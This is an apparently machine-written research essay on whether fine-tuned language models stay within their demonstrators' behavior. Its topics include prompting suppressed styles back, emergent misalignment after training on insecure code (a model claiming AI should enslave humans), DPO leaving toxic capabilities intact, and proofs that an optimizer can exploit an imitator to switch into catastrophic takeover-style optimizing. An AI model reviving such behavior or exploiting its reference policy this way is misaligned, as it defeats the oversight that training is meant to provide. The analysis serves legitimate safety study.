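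Suppose someone starts the reply with a few halting sentences, each 50 times more likely from a beginner than from a fluent writer. The odds that the reply continues in the beginner's style start at 1 to 9,999. The probability is 0.5% after one sentence, 20% after two, and 93% after three. If tuning had reduced the style to one reply in a billion, six such sentences would raise it to 94%. Each sentence multiplies the odds, so a style that would not appear in thousands of samples can return after a short paragraph.

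In practice, a language teacher can ask the model to write as a beginner would instead of writing a paragraph of halting sentences for it to continue. Tuned models are good at following such requests. Like the halting sentences, the request makes a beginner's style far more likely than an ordinary question would.

The calculation assumes that the model updates on text as Bayes' rule prescribes and that tuning changed only the starting odds, but neither is guaranteed. Tuning also teaches a model to treat the user's text as someone else's writing, so a user who types in beginner's English will usually get a fluent reply. Training could also specifically weaken the link between a context and the style that would normally follow it.

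Jang and colleagues showed that changing a prompt can bring back an answer that seemed to have disappeared. GPT-4o always answered A when they asked for 70% A and 30% B, but it usually answered B when they swapped the percentages.

However, neither prompt produced the requested mixture. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and telling the model about its own bias. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.52 with a plain request, 0.50 with examples and 0.43 with the best of the eight methods. Context can therefore switch the model from mostly giving one answer to mostly giving another without making it sample both in the requested proportions. Simple Bayesian updating on the examples doesn't explain this.

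Simulated opinion surveys show the same pattern. Researchers sometimes simulate respondents by describing a person in the prompt and asking a language model to answer as that person. Jang and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs. Randomizing the wording of each question and the order of its options reduced the error against real survey results by 21%. Each prompt still produced nearly fixed answers, but these differed between prompts, so a study that used only one wording would have missed many of them.

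Unexpected text can also widen a model's range of outputs. In Yang's (2026) dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which extends the work on branching factors, models received a task, a partial plan and a message about what had just happened. The branching factor of the next step was higher when the message was random noise or reported an event that spoiled part of the plan than when it reported that everything was going as expected. The effect was smaller in heavily tuned models. However, a higher branching factor doesn't show that any particular lost behavior has returned.

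### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recover variety by changing the prompt. For example, they ask for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this produced outputs that were, by their measure, 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests.

They trace the original loss of variety to the people who rate answers. Their hypothesis is that raters favor familiar text, so the reward has two parts:

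r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log P_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the actual quality of the reply, and α measures the raters' taste for typical text. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula for preference training gives

P_best(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model tells one twice as often as the other. With γ = 5, the tuned model tells it 32 times as often. If the reference model tells one joke 100 times as often, the tuned model's ratio is ten billion to one, and the ordinary request will almost never produce the rarer joke.

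To test the hypothesis, *Verbalized Sampling* examines 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters judged equally correct. The raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This supports the formula but doesn't prove that the raters were biased. More probable text may also be clearer, and a clearer answer can be more helpful even when both are equally correct.

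According to *Verbalized Sampling*, asking a model for five jokes with their probabilities produces more variety than asking for one joke because the most likely response changes. When the model is asked for one joke, the most likely response is the most typical joke. Asking for five makes a varied list more likely, since repeating one joke five times would be strange. The method needs no access to the model's parameters and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Asking for jokes with a stated probability below a threshold makes the results even more unusual.

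The probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request to list many answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, coverage was 92.4% for Llama 8B and 92.8% for GPT-4o with the plain list, and 89.3% and 77.6% with the original verbalized prompt. Much of the gain over asking for one joke at a time may therefore come from asking for a list, because the earlier jokes are in the model's context when it writes the next one.

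Karouzos and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". They tested whether Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, gave uniform answers because it wrote out its reasoning first. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply so that the model went straight to its answer.

This didn't bring the diversity back, apart from two small increases. The average distance between replies rose by 0.025 on IFEval, where the gap between Think and the base model was 0.153, and by 0.046 on stories, where the gap was about 0.34. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that written-out reasoning may give stories a common template.

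The two results are compatible. An empty reasoning section leads the model to skip a step but provides little evidence for one answer over another, so by Bayes' rule the odds between answers barely change. The model still gives one answer per call, usually the most probable one. The verbalized prompt asks for a different kind of output. The two studies also measure different things, since Karouzos and colleagues compared separate replies to an unchanged request, while much of the variety from a verbalized prompt is within a single reply.

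Karouzos and colleagues showed that the sameness of Think's answers does not come from the reasoning format, so switching the format off won't make the answers more varied. Their conclusion goes further than this, but their experiment doesn't cover every other change a user could make to the prompt. Verbalized sampling is also limited as evidence, because a more varied set of jokes doesn't show that any specific behavior, such as making threats, has returned.

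### Behaviors that come back worse

A behavior that can be brought back may still be worse than it was in the base model. Yang argues that a tuned model's reply settles on a path early, and that leaving this path produces worse results. Yang tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek R1's outputs, cutting off its answers to exam questions after 25 or 200 tokens and having it write new continuations. Performance dropped at both points, and sharply at the later one. Yang concludes that the alternative continuations are "not just less probable but often of lower quality".

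The experiment as described doesn't support that conclusion well. If a program keeps the first 200 tokens of an ordinary reply and samples the rest from the same model with the same settings, the result is another ordinary reply, so average accuracy should not change. Something else must explain the drop, possibly the scoring method. A later chapter of the dissertation describes a similar experiment scored by majority vote, in which branching early gave better results than branching late. Replies that share their first 200 tokens will often share a mistake, so voting among them helps less, even if each reply is as accurate on average as any other.

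The dissertation's tests of sampling settings support the general idea more strongly. With untruncated sampling at a higher temperature, which draws unlikely tokens more often, accuracy on science and mathematics questions fell from 63.0% to 50.5% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 66.3% to 59.7% for the DeepSeek-trained model. Less likely paths were therefore worse on average, at least on exam questions, which usually have one right answer and many wrong ones.

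In the reasoning-suppression experiment, the model also performed worse outside its usual format. Think could still answer without its reasoning, but Karouzos and colleagues report that its accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school math and by 32% on HumanEval's programming problems. On WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, its score dropped from 4.6 to 1.4. They warn that the model never saw anything like an empty reasoning section in training, so some of the decline may simply be due to the unfamiliar input.

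The quality of a recovered behavior matters more for some behaviors than for others. A model that can produce only clumsy insults can still insult people, but a computer program that almost works is useless. For behaviors that require skill, researchers therefore need to find an example and check that it is as competent as the base model's version.

### Training the model again

Olmo 3 contains an accidental test of retraining, because supervised fine-tuning for Instruct started from the supervised version of Think, whose outputs had already narrowed. Karouzos and colleagues report that the model regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity after this second round of training, which used about 2.2 million examples.

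The narrowing was therefore not permanent, but the result doesn't show where the recovered variety came from. The new training might have revived ways of writing that the base model had and Think no longer used, or it might have taught the model new ones from the new examples. The measurements can't distinguish these because a diversity score rises equally in both cases. Karouzos and colleagues add that some of the recovery may be a general effect of retraining a narrowed model.

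A more revealing test is to fine-tune a model on one narrow task and see whether other behaviors come back. Betley, Tan and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), although they were not looking for lost diversity. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

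The 6,000 examples contained only code, so the training didn't demonstrate any of those answers. The model must have drawn on what it had learned before, most plausibly from the villains and cranks in its pretraining text. In a controlled variation that supports this reading, the user in the examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, and training on the same kind of code did not produce the alarming answers. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about its author rather than on the flaws themselves.

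Bayes' rule suggests an explanation. Secretly insecure code is much more likely to come from a malicious author than from a helpful one, so training a model to write it may also make everything else a malicious author would write more likely. The experiment did not measure this directly, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues later found some support for it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified patterns of internal activity associated with such characters, and showed that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore the model's normal behavior. If so little training can switch the behavior on and off, each round probably does not teach it from scratch or erase it.

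Even so, the alarming answers were more than a return of the base model's old outputs. Fine-tuning on insecure code is new training, and it may have made such answers more common than they were before the original tuning. The experiment shows that an absent behavior could become common without training examples of it, but not that the model already had the behavior in finished form.

Older work looked for suppressed behaviors in a model's parameters. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, which was small and dated even then. They located vectors in its parameters that made toxic words more likely, then used DPO to train it to avoid toxic text. The model became much less toxic, but the vectors hardly changed. Many small changes elsewhere had shifted the model's internal activity away from the region that triggers them.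 When the researchers made a few of the vectors easier to trigger, the toxicity came back. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability rather than removed it.

*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) later found that DPO's effect was more widely distributed than Lee and colleagues had thought. Reduced activity in the most toxic neurons accounted for less than a third of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small changes across many other neurons, some of which wrote less in the toxic direction while others wrote in the opposite direction. This weakens the explanation that DPO works through a single detour around a few toxic vectors, but it doesn't imply that training erased them. Neither study shows that much larger models, with far more rounds of training, work the same way.

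Training can also prevent some of the loss in the first place. Song and colleagues added a bonus for answers that the model had rarely given before. For an answer that it had already given N times to the same question, the bonus was the smaller of 1 and

√(1/N)

One method gives the model a bonus that shrinks as it repeats an answer, so an answer it has given 100 times earns a tenth of the bonus of one it has given once. The simplest version helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently help on new ones, possibly because it rewarded the model for returning to wrong answers. A revised version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the result is positive for answers given fewer than four times and negative for those given more than four times. Another method penalizes repetition within the current batch of answers.

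Both bonuses did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on nearly all of the tests, which used up to 32 attempts per question. The loss of rare answers therefore comes partly from the training recipe. But the bonuses rely on counting how often a model has already given each answer, which works because a math question has few distinct answers, fewer than 50 on average in samples from the starting models. There are far too many possible short stories to count them this way.

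### Keeping a behavior out of pretraining

Some experiments instead filter the relevant text out of the pretraining data. A model that never sees that text should have much less for a prompt or a little extra training to revive.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models. For some of them, they filtered the training data to remove text about dual-use biology, which is knowledge that could help someone cure or cause disease. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the team saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

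They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on biological texts. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. The team reports that this was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after pretraining, which had generally not withstood more than a few dozen steps.

That difference is hard to see in a model's ordinary outputs. A tuned model that declines to discuss a pathogen and a filtered model that knows nothing about it may both give no dangerous answers in 10,000 samples. Their exact support is also the same. But the tuned model may need only a small push to start giving correct answers, whereas the filtered model would have to learn the subject first.

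Even filtering the training data did not make the behavior unreachable. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A model with a search engine might therefore find the information that its developers had filtered out.

Filtering also works better for some behaviors than others. Detailed knowledge about pathogens appears in a limited number of documents, and a model can't easily infer it from the rest. Rudeness is much more widespread, and a model trained on text without insults could probably still construct them from what it learned about anger, contempt and unflattering adjectives. Removing all of that material would leave a strange and probably not very useful model. Developers also have to decide what to filter before pretraining, which is the most expensive stage to repeat. Fine-tuning on vetted demonstrations costs far less,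 but it starts from a model already trained on many other people's writing.

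## What kind of bound demonstrators can set

The claim that a good imitator will not do what its demonstrators would never do could describe either of two limits. Let D(B) be the probability that the demonstrators show a behavior B, and M(B) the probability that the model does. A support bound means that M(B) = 0 whenever D(B) = 0. A probability bound allows M(B) to be positive but caps it. The simplest cap is

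M(B) ≤ D(B) + δ

If δ is 0.00001, a behavior that the demonstrators never show can appear in up to one reply in 100,000.

Other probability bounds cap the ratio instead:

M(B) ≤ c · D(B)

The model then shows a behavior at most c times as often as the demonstrators do. If this holds for every behavior, it is also a support bound, because the limit is zero for any behavior the demonstrators never show.

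### What the ceiling argument needs

Cohen and Hutter need only a cap on probability. They claim that an advanced imitator would "very likely" not take control and let humanity die out, and conclude that the risk is small. An imitator with a one in 10³⁰ chance of causing that outcome would violate the support bound, but their argument would still hold.

The acceptable probability of a catastrophic reply depends on how many replies the model will give. Suppose a model gives a trillion replies over its lifetime, and we want less than a 1% chance that any of them starts a catastrophe. The probability per reply must be below 10⁻¹⁴. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300 trillion clean samples to establish that, so the case for safety has to rest on something other than sampling.

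A bound could rest on the number of unusual steps a catastrophe requires. If a takeover needed 20 steps that no human would take, and the imitator had a 1% chance of taking each, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. This calculation assumes the steps are independent. If taking the first step makes the others likely, the chance is closer to 1%.

### Why imitation rules nothing out

Making a rare act even rarer barely reduces the loss in supervised training. If the demonstrators never perform an act, and a model gives it a probability of 10⁻⁵ but otherwise matches them perfectly, KL(demonstrators‖model) is only about 10⁻⁵ nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms).

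The data barely distinguish this model from one that gives the act no probability at all. Each demonstration without the act favors the second model by a factor of 1.00001. After 13,000 such demonstrations, roughly the size of InstructGPT's set, the ratio is only 1.14 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 300,000 of them.

Imitation bounds the probability that a model performs an act its demonstrators never perform. If the divergence between the demonstrators and the model is at most ε, that probability is at most 1 − exp(−ε), which is roughly ε when ε is small. A model within 10⁻⁵ nats of its demonstrators therefore performs such an act at most about once in 100,000 tries on average.

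However, the divergence is an average over the prompts in training. If one kind of prompt makes up a millionth of the data, the model can diverge from the demonstrators by 10 nats on those prompts and add only 10⁻⁵ nats to the average. At that divergence, the model could perform the forbidden act 99.995% of the time on those prompts.

A model that acts over many steps can also create unfamiliar situations for itself, because each mistake changes what it sees next. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result about models that imitate a demonstrator. If the imitator's error rate is ε per action in the demonstrator's situations, its error over T steps in its own situations is only guaranteed to be at most T²ε. With ε at 10⁻⁵ and 100 steps, that limit is 0.1.

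### How an optimizer can exploit a small probability

Developers often use an imitator as the reference model for reinforcement learning and penalize the new model for moving away from it. They hope this will keep the new model close to the people the imitator imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee this.

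Their Proposition 1 concerns a trusted policy τ, a base policy β that imitates it, and a proposed policy π. KL(π‖τ) can be infinite even when KL(τ‖β) and KL(π‖β) are both arbitrarily small. For example, suppose τ never performs an act, while β and π both perform it with probability 10⁻⁵. Then KL(τ‖β) is about 10⁻⁵ and KL(π‖β) is zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes performs the act and τ never does.

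In this example π is no more dangerous than the imitator, so the proposition shows only that the support bound is lost. The KL budget determines how much an optimizer can raise the act's probability. With a budget of 1 nat, it can raise the probability from 10⁻⁵ to about 12%. Making the act certain requires log(100,000), or about 11.5 nats.

That penalty is not fully reassuring, because Theorem 1 in the same paper shows that it need not be extremely large for the acts we fear most. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator ξ, which weighs every program that could have produced the demonstrators' actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as actions come in.

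The proof uses a utility function U, which the optimizer tries to maximize, and an event E that has never happened before, such as the agent seeing a certain kind of message for the first time.

1. Take any program ν that the imitator is considering as a model of the demonstrators.
2. Build a second program ν′ that copies ν until E happens, then searches for a policy that scores nearly as high as possible on U and follows it.
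3. The extra code in ν′ has to describe E, U and the score to aim for, and carry out the search. Call its length Δ bits. The starting weight of ν′ is then at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
4. Before E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
5. This is true for every ν, so when E happens, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's probability is on programs that start optimizing. An optimizer that joins them pays at most Δ · log 2 nats for the rest of its life.

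The theorem as published gives a slightly looser limit. For any score v below the maximum, some policy π scores above v with

KL(π‖ξ) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history)) ] / log 2

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ(history) is the probability the imitator assigned to everything so far, and d is a constant that covers the search code.

If Δ were 30 bits, an invented figure, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a billion. An optimizer could make the switch certain with a divergence of 21 nats from the imitator. Over a 1,000-token reply, that averages 0.02 nats per token, so the optimizer would appear to follow the imitator closely. Almost all of the divergence occurs at the switch, so the later steps do not compound the improbability as they did in the example of 20 separate mistakes.

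The content of the demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula. Even if the demonstrators would never behave like the optimizer, the imitator has no data on their behavior after E, so it can't rule out a simple change in that behavior. More demonstrations help only because they include more of the simple events, so any event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

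No real language model works like the idealized imitator, and the theorem does not establish how many bits the switch would take in a real model. The result also matters only if high scores on U are harmful, which depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence from an experiment with the language model Mixtral, in which the optimized behavior was bad but not catastrophic.

They do not conclude that KL divergence is a poor penalty. An alternative, total variation distance, limits the total probability that moves from one set of acts to another, however rare those acts were. They prove that under this limit, only acts that maximize the expected score become more likely, even if the base policy copies the demonstrators perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any act to which the base policy gives zero probability, but an ordinary imitator gives almost every act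 some probability.

The theorem resembles an older objection to imitation, raised by the AI researcher David Krueger. He suggested that "do X optimally" is often a simpler explanation of a person's behavior than "do X as a human would", so an imitator might learn to act optimally instead. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to explain all of its data, so it would need a cumbersome model in which people act like people in almost every context but optimize perfectly in a few special ones.

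The program ν′ in Theorem 1 is a cumbersome model of this kind. It has a low weight, so an imitator that only samples its next action will rarely follow it. Reinforcement learning can find and amplify it if doing so earns enough reward. The two papers are consistent because an imitator can be safe to sample from and still be an unsafe reference for an optimizer.

### An imitator that asks for help

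Cohen and colleagues describe a different kind of imitator that can give a support bound. It is also Bayesian, but it uses the most pessimistic prediction among its plausible models of the demonstrator instead of averaging over its models.

Rank the models by their current weight. A model is in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each possible action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

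P_imitator(a) = minimum of P_model(a) over the top set

The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is in the top set, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability. An act that the demonstrator would never perform then gets exactly zero. The guarantee that the true model always stays in the top set has a probability of at least

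1 − α / w

where w is the weight of the true model before any data arrive. A smaller α makes the imitator more careful, but it also keeps more models in the top set, so they disagree more and the imitator asks for help more often.

To illustrate the method, Cohen and colleagues simulate a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of one third, two thirds or one. That gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match the probabilities they want, so a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after the first recommendation without one.

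With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the chance of ever dropping the true model was at most about five in a billion. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator referred an average of 487 requests to the agent, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Only about three in eight steps include a request for a restaurant, so the agent had to handle about 4% of requests herself. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the best-supported model assigned a probability of 22% to a particular recommendation for the second client, while another plausible model assigned it 11%, and the imitator used the lower figure.

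The same pessimism repairs the KL penalty. In their later work on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues show that if the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, then for any policy π

KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator)

A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. They summarize the change as one from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

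### What the guarantee costs

The pessimistic imitator never completely stops asking for help. If θ is the probability of a query at each step, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24 / w + 12)

where A is the number of available actions. The sum is finite, so queries become rarer, but their total number can still grow without limit. If θ fell as one over the square root of the step number, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the imitator would make around 2,000 queries in a million steps.

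The limit is also extremely loose. For the travel agent, it comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the imitator needed only a few hundred queries. The imitator's performance in this small example is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

A related theorem covers events that are unlikely rather than impossible. Cohen and colleagues show that as the probability of a bad event when the demonstrator acts the whole time approaches zero, so does its probability when the imitator acts instead, provided the true model stays in the top set and the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chooses it.

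But the limit may approach zero very slowly as P shrinks. Suppose the imitator makes one decision between two actions, the true model starts with a weight of one half, and α is 0.01. Even with these generous values, the formula gives a limit below 100% only if P is less than about 10⁻²¹⁴. For the travel agent's settings over the full run, P would have to be far smaller still. The theorem gives a strict support bound when P is exactly zero, but no useful number for realistic small probabilities.

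Handing a decision to the demonstrator can change how likely an action is. Suppose a demonstrator chooses A or B with equal probability, and the imitator is sure about A but not about B. The imitator chooses A itself half the time and otherwise asks the demonstrator, who chooses A in half of those cases, so A happens 75% of the time instead of 50%. In general, one step can multiply an action's probability by up to 1 + θ, and these factors compound over a long run.

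The result also assumes that one of the imitator's models describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic. They suggest that an approximately correct model might be good enough but leave the proof to later work. They also concede that they can't offer general guidance on choosing α, because nobody knows the true model's starting weight.

Cohen presented the method online in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), where the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy questioned how many queries it would need. If each wrong model behaves well until a different critical moment, the imitator may have to ask for help once for each. Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail early, on ordinary data. Christiano accepted that this could hold for a while but wanted a theorem covering the later stage, when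 only competent, malicious models are left.

Kosoy sketched another algorithm for a simplified case, in which the number of queries depends on the total weight of malicious models divided by the weight of the true one. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that this ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He and Cohen disagreed about the relative lengths of these programs, which nobody has written. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler, because a malicious model has to predict the demonstrator and also determine when to act maliciously. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a much longer one and run it.

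Nobody knows how to run the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the top set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because all the models could miss the same possibility. They also expect that any method that keeps an AI system close to human behavior will limit how far the system can surpass human performance.

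### Quantilizers and the effect of narrowing

A quantilizer provides a bound more simply, and it shows what narrowing does in an ideal case. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an AI system that has the task of making money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

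A quantilizer uses a score, such as profit, to rank the acts that the demonstrators perform, and keeps only the top fraction q. It then chooses among these acts at random, in proportion to how often the demonstrators choose them. If q is 1, it imitates the demonstrators. When q is close enough to zero, it always takes the highest-scoring act that the demonstrators perform.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer chooses any act at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators do:

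P_quantilizer(a) ≤ D(a) / q

This caps the ratio, so an act with zero probability stays at zero, but with q = 0.01 any other act can become up to 100 times as likely.

Suppose the demonstrators choose evenly among 10,000 investment plans, one of which would crash the market. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps 100 of these plans, which cuts the support by 99% and halves the entropy, from 13.3 bits to 6.6. The risk of a crash falls from one in 10,000 to zero if the quantilizer discards the dangerous plan, but rises to one in 100 if it keeps that plan.

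If the score is unrelated to danger, these possibilities average out. The dangerous plan has a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, so before we see the ranking, the risk is still one in 10,000. But crashing the market could be very profitable for someone who has bet on a crash. The dangerous plan would then be more likely to make the top 1%, and the narrower system would be more dangerous than its demonstrators.

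Carey also restates Taylor's guarantee about damage that the score leaves out. If the demonstrators' acts cause an average of k units of such damage, the quantilizer's acts cause at most k/q on average. Hidden damage of $1 per act could therefore become $100 with q = 0.01. The guarantee assumes that the hidden effects can't be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. It also covers only acts that the demonstrators perform. If a system gives any other act a positive probability, the possible damage has no limit.

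That last condition is hard for trained systems to meet. Carey built quantilizers for three simulated tasks by training neural networks on the highest-scoring human demonstrations, which is essentially supervised fine-tuning on selected examples. The networks only approximated an ideal quantilizer, so the ideal quantilizer's guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

The quantilizers outperformed reinforcement learning, which learned to exploit the score in all three tasks. In a pinball game, for example, a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. But only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot learns to move, substantially outperformed plain imitation. In the pinball game and a driving task, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the pinball game was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee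 applied even in principle. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines overstates these results.

### The three steps applied to tuned models

The inference that a fine-tuned model is limited by its vetted demonstrators because its outputs are less diverse assumes, first, that tuning reduces diversity. Most experiments support this, with some exceptions. The inference also assumes that behaviors missing from the outputs have been removed. An ideal quantilizer removes them by construction, but a language model still gives them nonzero probability, so they remain in its exact support. Whether they remain in its accessible support has to be measured separately, because a diversity score can't settle it.

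Even if the missing behaviors really were gone, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The ideal quantilizer removes 99% of the original behaviors without adding anyone new to imitate. Everything it does still comes from the original demonstrators, and it selects which of their acts to keep by score. To reach the conclusion, we also have to know that the vetted demonstrators would show the behavior that remains.

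Supervised tuning on demonstrations from vetted people comes closest to satisfying that requirement, because it is still imitation. On requests like those in the training set, closely matching the demonstrators bounds the probability of a behavior, provided the match is good enough for that behavior. If 13,000 demonstrations contain no scams, the 3/n rule implies only that the demonstrators write scams in fewer than about one in 4,300 replies. People who know the demonstrators may be confident that the true rate is much lower, but training uses only the examples.

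For requests unlike the demonstrations, the model depends more on what it learned in pretraining. We can think of a tuned model as imitating a crowd of writers in which the vetted ones have gained most of the weight. The other writers from pretraining keep a small share, which a prompt can increase. A few halting sentences can bring back a beginner's English, and the right request can restore most of the weight a fraudster lost. The limits of the pretraining population still apply wherever a prompt brings these writers back.

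This matters a great deal for the risk of fraud and hardly at all for the risk of extinction, because some people in that population have committed fraud but none have taken over the world.

The support bound excludes almost nothing when the demonstrators are language models, as they mostly were for Olmo 3, because the softmax gives every possible output a positive probability. Filtering the demonstrators' answers can remove some behaviors from the training set, but the student model's own softmax gives those behaviors a positive probability again.

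Preference training departs from the demonstrators more directly, because it optimizes a reward. Suppose the demonstrators give replies A and B equally often and never give C. The base model copies them almost perfectly but gives C a probability of 10⁻⁵. If the reward model scores C higher than the others by 15 times β, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of C by exp(15), or about 3.3 million, which raises its probability to 97%.

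Tuning reduced the model's entropy from 1 bit to about 0.2 bits by concentrating probability on a reply that no demonstrator gave. The tuned model's divergence from the base model is about 11 nats, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

This doesn't make preference training less safe than imitation in general. Raters can give insults and scams low scores, and the same formula then makes them far rarer than imitating the demonstrators would. But this protection depends on the raters' judgment and on how well the reward model captures it. If the reward model doesn't penalize a harm, the fact that no demonstrator would commit it offers little protection.

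### When a low probability is low enough

Someone who cares about what an AI system does can reasonably argue that a support bound was never necessary. A model that follows its demonstrators closely enough may do harm so rarely that nobody needs to worry, just as engineers don't require a bridge to have zero chance of collapse. This is a good argument for plain imitation, and Cohen and Hutter's wording suggests it.

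The answer depends on how much harm a single failure would do, as well as on the number of chances to fail. A company might accept 10,000 slightly rude jokes a week, but not one set of working instructions for a biological weapon.

Cohen and colleagues give a reason to be stricter about the rarest events. They argue that an event's rarity under human control is some evidence of how bad it might be, because people keep devastating outcomes very unlikely. A rise from 1% to 2% should then worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, since people may have had very good reason to prevent the second event. An additive bound with a δ of 1% allows both rises equally.

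A low probability also protects only if no one selects for the behavior, deliberately or not. A user who draws 100,000 replies and keeps the most harmful one has a 63% chance of finding a behavior with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and a developer who trains against a flawed reward may unintentionally make it common. We therefore can't use a bound on what the model does when sampled once to predict what it does after selection, unless the bound caps the ratio and we know how strong the selection is. For example, keeping the top 1% of a model's outputs can raise the probability of a harm from one in a billion to at most one in ten million.

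## How narrow outputs can fall outside the demonstrators' range

Entropy and the other diversity measures show how concentrated a model's outputs are, but not which outputs it produces. If training switches a model from 8 equally likely courteous replies to 8 equally likely threats, its entropy stays at 3 bits. Narrower outputs could therefore be the best of what the demonstrators do, the worst of it, or something they never do.

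### Fewer moves, better or worse play

The difference is easy to see in chess, because a chess program can grade every move. Suppose that in some position every demonstrator picks the best move 40% of the time and each of six errors 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly picks moves at the same rates when sampled at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so the best move's share becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%.

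| Temperature | Best move | Each of the six errors | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 2.52 bits |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% | 1.55 bits |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

Diversity falls at each step, while the model outplays every demonstrator by a wider margin. It improves because it has stopped making the demonstrators' errors, not because it has learned new moves.

A low temperature favors the most common move, whether or not that move is good. In another position, the demonstrators might play a tempting blunder 40% of the time, find the best move 30% of the time, and make each of three lesser errors 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator blunders 57% of the time, and close to 0 it always blunders. Its entropy is then zero, as in the first position, but it plays worse than any of its demonstrators. Olmo 3's losses on TruthfulQA may have a similar cause, since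 many people believe the false answers to those questions.

### Chess models that outplay their demonstrators

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the favorable case with real chess games. They define transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the demonstrators who produced its data. They trained several 50-million-parameter models on games from Lichess, a free chess site, and capped player ratings in each model's training data at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw the games only as text, one character at a time, and were not given the rules. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

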